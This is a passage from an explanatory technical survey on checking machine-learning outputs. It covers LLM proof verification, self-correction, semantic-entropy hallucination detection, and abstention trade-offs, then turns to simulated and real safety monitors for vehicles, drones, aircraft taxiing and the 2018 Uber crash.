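Mathematical proofs are a harder test because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or depended on an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, 780 steps (42%) were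 wrong.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models grade the steps. They report two averages of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught, and both shares can be calculated from these averages. The table lists the calculated shares for six of the models, with the higher one taken to be the share of correct steps accepted, because Pandit and colleagues found that the models accepted steps too readily.

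| Model doing the checking | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 5.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 11.8% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5.5% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 1.8% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 1.6% | 40% |

The weakest checkers flagged almost nothing. Of the steps Llama-3.3-70B approved, 40% were wrong, compared with 42% of all steps, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct. GPT-5's approval was much stronger evidence, but one in seven of the steps it approved was still wrong. Newer models have since replaced all six, and these figures do not show how well the newer models check proofs or how hard their own mistakes are to find.

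Some of the accepted mistakes were obvious. One solution from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the claim that two expressions were equal everywhere, but the proof covered only one point. A smaller model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

The difficulty of the problems also matters a great deal. A model built specifically to check mathematics scored 78.3 out of 100 on an older test of finding the first mistake in a solution, which mostly used easier problems, but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. A designer who relied on the older score would have greatly overestimated how well the model could check difficult proofs.

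Models did better when they reasoned longer about each step. gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. But taking a vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B worked no better than using one. Longer reasoning can find mistakes that a quick reading misses, but voting adds little because the quick readings mostly miss the same mistakes.

Pandit and colleagues also looked at how the three solvers graded their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught the smallest share of mistakes in its own work. Favouritism might explain this in part, but some of Gemini's mistakes must have been hard for both models to spot, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of mistakes in Gemini's proofs.

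On most problems, each solver correctly graded a larger share of its steps than it had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This comparison is easy to pass, though. If 60% of the steps are right, a checker that accepts every step grades 60% correctly, so a model does better at checking than at solving if it flags even slightly more wrong steps than correct ones.

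### Turning an alarm into a correction

Samanta and colleagues separated detecting an error from repairing it. They had models write their reasoning one complete step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model looked for the first faulty step, discarded it and everything after it, and continued from the steps that remained.

The first experiments with this procedure used an oracle, a program that has the correct answers and indicates whether the model's answer is wrong. Across eight models and six sets of problems, the procedure gave gains of 20–40%. The models found a suitable place to restart in 60–80% of cases when they had written in separate steps, but in only 30–45% when they had written continuous text. Restarting before the first mistake made a correct answer two to four times as likely as restarting after it.

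Samanta and colleagues had no perfect record of where the mistakes were, so they used the judgement of three larger models, which all agreed on the first faulty step only 51% of the time. They used this standard mainly to compare structured with unstructured reasoning. They leave open whether the models corrected their mistakes or did better because they retried from a better starting point.

Without the oracle, the models had to judge their own answers, and the procedure did more harm than good. A single self-check made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. The self-check also became worse at identifying correct answers over successive rounds, so a correct answer that it repeatedly flagged as wrong was likely to be replaced eventually.

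When the self-check raised an alarm but the model could then find no faulty step, 51.3% of the initially correct answers ended up wrong. When the model ran out of attempts without accepting an answer, 77.4% did. Samanta and colleagues therefore discarded the revision in both situations and restored the first answer, which removed much of the damage. With this rule, the procedure fixed more answers than it broke and did better than two earlier methods of self-correction on every model except the smallest.

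The rule treats an inconsistency between two of the model's judgements as a reason to distrust the alarm. This is sensible when false alarms cause most of the harm. It would be less attractive in a system where acting on a wrong first answer is dangerous, since the restored answer has failed a check and may still be wrong.

### Training a model to judge itself

Chen and colleagues tested whether training could make self-checking more accurate. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained two copies of each. One copy was trained to solve mathematics problems, and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They showed the second copy equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and rewarded it for each accurate verdict.

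To test the result, they had the models judge solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped all three models, but its advantage over training to solve shrank from 16 percentage points for the smallest to less than one for the largest. Chen and colleagues did not test bigger models, and their results give little reason to expect a large advantage in them.

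The copies trained to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, but wrote much less text, with the largest writing only about a quarter as much. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the copies recognizing mistakes better as they reason. Their evidence is that, when models were given partial solutions with errors inserted by another model, the copy trained to judge recovered more often than the others.

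The smallest model also combined a vote among its answers with its own verdicts on them. After the model was trained to judge answers, adding the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another. Before that training, adding them had lowered one result from 14.3% to 10.7%. Training can therefore turn self-checking from harmful to mildly useful, at least on mathematics and in small models.

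Chen and colleagues left out every question on which all the model's sampled answers were wrong, because such questions seemed too hard for it to learn from. The training therefore concentrated on mistakes that the model sometimes avoids, and the training's success on those mistakes is limited evidence about mistakes that the model makes every time.

### What the check receives

A check can be accurate and still fail because it examines the wrong thing. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a system in which a language model divided mathematics problems into parts and an ordinary algebra program checked the results. The program passed all 42 tests. But in use, the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem, or changed the final answer after the program had checked the parts. In other cases, the language model had chosen the condition to check.

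One problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. The program substituted 2 into the equation and accepted the answer because the equation held. It missed the omission of 0 because it checked only the values the model proposed. Yin fixed this by having the program find all the solutions and compare the complete set with the model's answer. This works for many equations but not for a medical diagnosis, where no program can list every possibility.

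Yin also tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's set of checks for language-model applications. Switching on one fact-checking option had no effect unless the operator also enabled the check that used it. With that check off, contradictory statements passed in all 30 trials. The system gave no warning, so an operator could not have told whether the check was off or had found nothing wrong.

Yin concludes that every failure he catalogued came from what the verifier received, not from its judgement. His evidence for this general claim is weak. He worked alone, used one family of models, wrote the tests himself and did not measure the checks' detection and false alarm rates. In the mathematics experiment, the model solved all 20 problems in each of three runs without the checking system, but only 16, 15 and 13 with it. The system had no errors to remove, so the experiment could show harm but no improvement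 in accuracy.

The example of the missing 0 holds for any sample size, because substitution can never reveal a solution that nobody proposed. But the conclusion about judgement applies to a reliable algebra program, not to language models used as checkers. In *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B was given the problem and the whole solution and still missed 90% of the wrong steps.

A model can also receive the right evidence and use it poorly. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Each model produced four or eight answers and then chose the best one, with or without the picture. Across five models, two sets of questions and both numbers of answers, leaving out the picture helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. These results are more even than Wu and colleagues suggest when they emphasise that choosing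 without the picture worked better. If the models had been checking their answers against the picture, leaving it out should have hurt much more consistently.

Taking the model's most common answer worked better than letting the model choose among its answers when given the picture in 19 of the 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, on geometry questions, one model was right 44.2% of the time with a single answer, 48.3% with a vote among eight answers, and 23.5% when it chose from the eight. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to solve the problem again when asked to choose. Counting agreement is an attractive basis for a monitor because it requires no judgement from the model.

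### Comparing answers by meaning

Simply comparing the wording of repeated answers would raise too many alarms. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" differ as text but say the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method, it has three steps:

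1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, using a language tool that judges whether one statement follows from another.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The three terms are 0.5 × ln 0.5, 0.3 × ln 0.3 and 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.347, −0.361 and −0.322. Their sum with the sign reversed is about 1.03. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30, and if all ten agree, it is 0. The designer chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

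Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, so its answers to the same question may contradict one another. A model with no information about someone's date of birth might give a different year each time. Semantic entropy is well suited to detecting these errors and needs no extra training of the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method consistently detected errors better than measures based on the model's confidence in individual pieces of text.

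The method can raise false alarms when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a French city might give ten different cities and reach an entropy of 2.30 without making a mistake.

Other detectors compare the words themselves. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word of an answer occurs in the answer and the other samples together, and treats rare words as suspicious. Its basic estimate of a word's probability is the word's count plus one, divided by the total number of words plus the number of different words. Suppose there are 100 words, 40 of them different. If "1915" occurs once and "1912" nine times, their estimated probabilities are 2/140 and 10/140. The negative logarithms of these probabilities give "1915" a score of about 4.2 and "1912" a score of about 2.6, so the rarer year is rated more suspicious even if it is correct. The module also counts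 words with similar meanings, which this calculation omits.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases. A model that learned a false date from its training data may repeat it every time, and more samples would only make the date look better established, much as further readings made Roxanne's unchecked fuel gauge look more reliable.

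The problem can arise even without complete agreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten samples will be identical. Even if one sample differs, the entropy is only 0.33, which most designers would probably accept.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines such mistakes and calls them *self-consistent errors*. As models grow larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase. The study tested four common types of detector, and all had serious difficulty with self-consistent errors.

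These results imply that a detector can catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. The same happened with the road-sign monitor, which caught only errors on blurred signs and therefore caught none once engineers had trained the component to read those signs.

The usual tool for reading a network's internal states is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the internal activity that accompanied answers already labelled right or wrong. A probe does not need to compare repeated answers, so it could detect an error that the model makes every time, but only if the model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers. If the model processes a false date in the same way as a true one, a probe cannot distinguish them.

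*Too Consistent to Detect* therefore adds internal activity from a second language model. The reasoning is that different models often make different self-consistent errors, so an answer that looks normal in the first model's activity may look abnormal in the second's. The combined probe detected self-consistent errors much better in three model families. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that models check unrelated models' answers better than their own.

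A probe that draws on a second model is no longer pure self-monitoring, and the second model provides an independent check only to the extent that its training differs from the first's. If both learned the same false date from a widely copied web page, the second model may not help the probe detect the error. Training the probe also requires labelled errors, which make hallucination detection possible in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

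### The cost of withholding answers

When a check raises an alarm, the system can abstain by telling the user that it has no reliable answer, which is a language model's version of a halt. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that abstaining when semantic entropy is high raised accuracy on the remaining answers. However, abstaining sometimes leaves users without an answer when the model had the right one.

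The table gives a rough estimate of this loss by applying the rates from Samanta and colleagues' results to 1,000 hypothetical answers, 700 of them correct. They had their models try again after an alarm, but a model could instead abstain in response to the same alarms. The last three rows use nine verdicts on each answer.

| Rule for withholding an answer | Correct answers withheld | Answers given | Wrong answers among those given |
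|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 30% |
| The only verdict is unfavourable | 232 | 563 | 17% |
| All nine are unfavourable | 38 | 858 | 23% |
| Most of the nine are unfavourable | 211 | 579 | 15% |
| At least one of the nine is unfavourable | 484 | 232 | 7% |

To reduce the share of wrong answers from 30% to 7%, the system would have to withhold more than two-thirds of the correct ones. At the first check it would probably withhold somewhat fewer, because the rates are averages over several rounds and the models became worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds. The rates also come from models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and a better checker would withhold fewer correct answers for the same reduction in wrong ones.

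How often a system should abstain depends on what the user can do next. If a doctor can look up a dose in a reference book, withholding a correct answer loses the doctor a minute, and withholding a wrong one may prevent serious harm. A person with no other source loses more when a correct answer is withheld. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum* notes that training has tended to reward fluent answers over well-judged abstention, so designers often have to add the option to abstain after training.

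Outside evidence can help a system abstain on the right questions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes systems that compose their answers from a set of approved documents and can refuse when none of them supports an answer. Such a system could flag a false date even if the model repeats it every time, provided that the documents give the correct date and the system compares the two properly.

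## Simulations of vehicles and aircraft with and without a monitor

A test on recorded images or questions ends when the monitor passes or halts an output. The detection rate therefore does not show whether a vehicle would then crash, which is what matters on the road. Engineers can investigate this safely in a simulator by running the same trip with and without a monitor.

### Harmless errors, late alarms and costly halts

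Many errors do no harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement. A controller may also cope with conditions it never trained on. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. With many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed up.

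An alarm can also be correct but too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If the brakes engage one second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, it just stops in time. If they engage half a second later, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. Both alarms would count as successes in a detection rate measured on still images.

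Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly may be enough. A car that stopped for every object the laser detected would lose much of its availability.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To take these effects into account, Guerin and colleagues give each output of the learned component two scores. The *safety return* adds up how safe the system is at each later step of the trip, and the *mission return* adds up its progress. They define three measures, each averaged over the test inputs:

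- *Safety gain* is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety return a perfect component would achieve minus the safety return with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the component would cause without a monitor.

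In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the car mislabeled 50, and the monitor halted 40 of the wrong labels and 95 of the correct ones. Under the simplest scoring, the safety return is 0 when a wrong label passes and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 when the monitor halts a correct label and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is then 40/1,000 = 0.040, the residual hazard is 10/1,000 = 0.010, and the availability cost is 95/1,000 = 0.095.

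This scoring treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that in 45 of the 50 errors the car reads a 30 sign as a 20, with a harm of 0.1 each, and that in the other five it reads a stop sign as a 30, with a harm of 1 each. The monitor catches 40 of the minor errors and none of the misread stop signs. The total harm is 45 × 0.1 + 5 × 1 = 9.5 without the monitor and 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 1 = 5.5 with it. The last row of the table also assumes a harm of 0.05 for each of the 135 halts, because the car brakes hard.

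| Assumption | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are equally harmful | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Misread stop signs do ten times as much harm as the other errors | 0.004 | 0.0055 |
| As above, and every halt does some harm | −0.00275 | 0.01225 |

The monitor's detection rate is 80% in every row, but in the last one the car would be safer without it.

### Braking for a pedestrian and landing a drone

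Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A neural network located pedestrians in the camera image, and the car braked if one was in its path. The researchers degraded the image in twelve ways, for example with smoke, rain or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image's contrast fell too low or if a detected pedestrian appeared too suddenly between frames.

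They first tested whether the monitor caught the network's errors in individual frames. The safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard was 0.060, so the monitor caught about three-quarters of the faulty frames. The availability cost was only 0.065.

They then scored it on what happened to the car. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and the monitor prevented half of those accidents. The safety gain and residual hazard were therefore both 0.075. The availability cost rose to 0.80, because each run had up to 220 frames and a single alarm ended the run. This figure overstates how much a false alarm disrupts driving, since a real car could drive on afterwards. The simulation also made braking look more effective than it is by letting the car stop instantly.

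Their other example is a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a reduced-resolution camera image and proposes landing areas without roads or buildings. A monitor re-examines each area at full resolution and rejects it if it contains a forbidden pixel. If no area remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

On 420 original and degraded photographs, the monitor appeared to remove about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each proposed area separately, but it removed about a third when they scored only the place where the drone would land. On some images the monitor reduced safety, because rejecting a safe area can leave the drone with no better option than the parachute. False alarms in this case therefore reduce safety as well as availability.

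### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

The studies of pedestrian avoidance and drone landing each used a fixed network, but manufacturers keep training theirs. If a monitor's detection rate stayed the same as the controller learned, manufacturers could measure it once, then estimate each new controller's accident rate by multiplying its hazard rate by the share of hazards the monitor misses. This would take much less testing than measuring the accident rate of every new combination of controller and monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether the detection rate does stay the same.

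A neural network learned to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and was saved at five stages of training, called C1 to C5. It controlled the car directly from sensor data. The monitor used no machine learning and had its own LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object, and triggered emergency braking if the remaining distance was too short.

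The researchers created 150 trips across a simulated town and ran each in four traffic conditions, with four random variations of each condition, making 2,400 scenarios. The default condition had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Simply repeating a trip with the monitor switched on would not have been a fair test. A false alarm could have slowed the car early on, so that it never met the hazard that had caused the crash. Terrosi and colleagues therefore tested each controller in two stages:

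1. They ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded all the controller's actions.
2. They replayed the recorded actions with the monitor switched on, but let it apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before a crash. If the car avoided the crash, they counted a success.

The detection rate in this study is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so detecting an obstacle without stopping in time counts as a failure. The table compares C2 and C5, the two safest controllers on average. The crash rates are per kilometre.

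| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Detection rate with C2 | Detection rate with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 alone crashed less than C2 alone in all four conditions. With the monitor, it crashed more in all four, although the difference in default traffic was only about 4%.

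With twice as many vehicles, C2 crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor and 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1725 times with it. C5 crashed 0.51 times per kilometre without the monitor and 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.204 times with it. Further training removed about 0.21 crashes per kilometre that the monitor would have prevented, but added about 0.03 that it could not prevent. The monitor would have had to prevent at least 66% of C5's crashes for the monitored car to be as safe with C5 as with C2.

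In the earlier example of blurred and muddy signs, training removed only errors that the monitor was already catching, so the residual error stayed the same. Here, training raised the rate of crashes that the monitor could not prevent. According to Terrosi and colleagues, C2's mistakes were well matched to the monitor's abilities, and further training partly destroyed that match. They do not break the crashes down by type, so the results do not show what C5 did that the monitor handled badly. C5 may have approached obstacles in ways that left less room to brake.

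An engineer who assumed that the monitor's detection rate with C2 also applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic conditions, which is 39% below the actual rate of 0.174. The monitor used no training data and a different sensor from the controller, but its detection rate still depended on which hazards the controller created. In terms of the probability models, retraining can change the covariance between the monitor's failures and the controller's.

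Terrosi and colleagues call the result a "proof of existence". They argue that a safety case cannot assume such reversals are rare or impossible, but they do not claim that reversals are common in real cars. Even their best controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in default traffic, and they trained only one series of controllers, so nobody can tell from the study how often a reversal would occur. With the monitor, C5 was safer than C1 in every condition, so the reversal was not the overall trend. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers should test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

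The study cannot show whether the monitor would itself cause crashes, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was otherwise certain. Every version of the car was therefore bound to be at least as safe with the monitor as without it. On a real road, the monitor could brake at any time. With C5 and doubled vehicle traffic, it raised a false alarm in 0.8% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one about every 12 seconds, although the alarms probably came in clusters. Terrosi and colleagues note that a controller might also learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely on its own, but that would cause the monitor to brake dangerously.

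### An aircraft taxiing with a badly trained network

For an aircraft on the ground, the monitor can check directly whether the aircraft is drifting off the runway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes such a system, developed at the aerospace company Collins. It follows the ASTM F3269 design, and its complex function is a neural network that estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images to guide the steering. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's experimental taxiing system and received support from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

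Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration and serves as a last resort when the other two are unavailable.

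The inertial monitor is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. For example, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position estimate wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. Glare or worn paint could cause errors in both the vision monitor and the neural network.

The system selects the monitor with the highest current confidence, predicts where the aircraft would stop, and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to resume normal operation. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses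 between monitors and commands, with a proof that the software meets those specifications.

The engineers deliberately trained the network badly so that it would behave dangerously. In one demonstration, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In another, they trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitoring system intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe.

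Cofer gives no number of runs, detection rate or false alarm rate, so the examples show that the monitors can contain a badly trained network, but not how reliably. Both examples involve the same type of fault, a network that was not trained for the current lighting, and neither tests what happens when GPS fails at the same time. A conference paper on the project, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), also presents the system as a demonstration of how several technologies could ensure safe operation.

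Taxiing, like ground collision avoidance, suits this approach unusually well because conventional instruments can measure the danger and stopping is usually safe. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network itself.

### Monitors that predict a violation

A monitor that waits until a vehicle is too close to an obstacle may leave too little time to respond. Lin and colleagues built one that looks five time steps ahead. For a small simulated racing car in a corridor, it works as follows:

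1. A neural network takes the car's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor finds the closest predicted distance to a wall and subtracts the required minimum of 0.3 metres.
3. It raises an alarm if the result is smaller than a margin that allows for prediction errors.
4. After those five steps, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the margin.

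If the closest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, the car has 0.2 metres to spare. With a margin of 0.25 metres, the monitor would raise an alarm.

The margin comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, a version of conformal prediction for changing conditions. The monitor sets the margin so that a share δ of past prediction errors would have exceeded it. It starts with δ = 0.1 and updates it after each step:

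δ(new) = δ(old) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. Each time an error exceeds the margin, δ falls by 0.0045, which widens the margin. Each time one does not, δ rises by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one error in ten exceeds the margin.

Unlike the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, this one does not require new cases to resemble the old ones. But it applies to an average over a long period. In the corridor tests, which lasted at most 200 steps, the guaranteed share of errors within the margin was just under 80%, not 90%. The errors outside the margin can also occur together at the most dangerous moments, such as in a sharp corner.

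When the monitor made large prediction errors under new conditions, Lin and colleagues saved those cases and used them to train additional predictors. The table shows results for the corridor car with five of its 21 laser beams missing, and for a simulated racing car on a track with up to five other vehicles. A violation means the car came closer to an obstacle than the minimum distance.

| Test and method | Violations detected | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps |
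|---|---|---|---|
| Missing beams, prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Missing beams, adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Missing beams, adaptive margin and extra training | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five vehicles, prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five vehicles, adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five vehicles, adaptive margin and extra training | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

With missing beams, most of the improvement came from the extra training. The 94% therefore applies to a monitor already trained on this fault, and the 56% is a better guide to how it would perform when the fault first occurs. With five other vehicles, the adaptive margin was enough to detect nearly all violations, but about four in ten of the final system's alarms were false.

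Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the car's state, the map and the position of every obstacle. The missing laser beams affected the controller but not the monitor. On a real road, the monitor might depend on another neural network for this information, which is the weakness that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in self-driving cars. The study measured alarms but not how many collisions responding to them would have prevented.

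### Estimating risk when the monitor cannot see everything

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. In one example, an aircraft approaches a runway that ground vehicles are crossing. The monitor estimates the probability of a collision using only noisy observations of the vehicles.

The method uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which a system moves between states with certain probabilities and an observer can see those states only indirectly. It learns a range for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose a waiting vehicle drives onto the runway in 3 of 10 recorded cases. A simple model would set the probability at 30%. If the method starts with a range of practically 0% to 100% and gives it the weight of ten observations, the lower limit becomes 3/20 = 15% and the upper limit 13/20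 = 65%. With 300 cases out of 1,000, the range would be about 29.7% to 30.7%. The monitor calculates the highest risk consistent with all the ranges, so its estimates are most cautious where there is little data.

Skurka and colleagues compared its estimates with those of an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of the same observations. In one test, where a robot had to avoid another robot, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. In a larger version of this test, the monitor that used ranges took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 2 for the one that used single probabilities.

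The ranges are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities only if the model includes the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, their monitor also underestimated some risks. On the two largest airport models, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the researchers drew no strong conclusions. Their test systems were themselves Markov models, so the results do not show how well the method would work at an airport where drivers behave in ways that no state in the model describes.

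### Learning which conditions are unsafe

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to assess conditions instead of individual outputs. They started with a network that read 98% of German speed-limit signs correctly. They added five levels of blur and five of haze to 4,110 images and measured the network's accuracy on each of the 25 combinations.

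They then assigned each combination to one of three levels based on accuracy. Fifteen combinations had accuracy above 70% and allowed normal driving, seven had accuracy between 40% and 70% and required a lower top speed, and three had accuracy below 40% and required a handover to a person or a stop. A second network, trained to predict the level from the image alone, was correct for 92% of the test images.

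A monitor that always predicted normal driving would have been right 60% of the time, so this monitor had learned something useful. But versions of the same photographs almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data, because the researchers shuffled the altered images before dividing them. They also tested the monitor only on the types of blur and haze it was trained on, using still images and no simulated car. With the thresholds they chose for illustration, even a perfect monitor would allow normal driving in conditions where the sign-reading network misread nearly 30% of signs.

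Vardal and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off. They suggest that in a stream of images, the monitor might wait for several high-risk images before raising an alarm. This would reduce false alarms caused by a single odd image, but it would delay correct alarms. At ten images a second, waiting for four more images after the first would take 0.4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels between five and six metres in that time.

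## The record of halting in deployed automated vehicles

In 2018, Uber was testing automated cars on public roads. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case the emergency was not real. Vardal and colleagues likewise suggest accepting a delay to limit false alarms from their monitor.

### A one-second delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It hit her at about 63 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

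| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
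| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software detects an emergency and the delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever her label changed, Uber's software treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she was crossing the road. Some of the monitors described earlier would raise an alarm at such repeated label changes. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

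The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or very abruptly. According to the NTSB, Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the operator in the driver's seat took over first. But no alert sounded when the delay began. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

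After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Because it could not, it planned a gentle slowdown and did not try to reduce the force of the impact.

When the one-second delay began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was a little over 20 metres from the point of impact. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. By this rough calculation, which ignores the time brakes need to take hold, full braking at that moment would have stopped the car at about the point where it hit her. The same braking one second later would have left it travelling at about 58 km/h. Uber's software also never braked harder than 0.71 g, so the delay was not the only obstacle to stopping in time.

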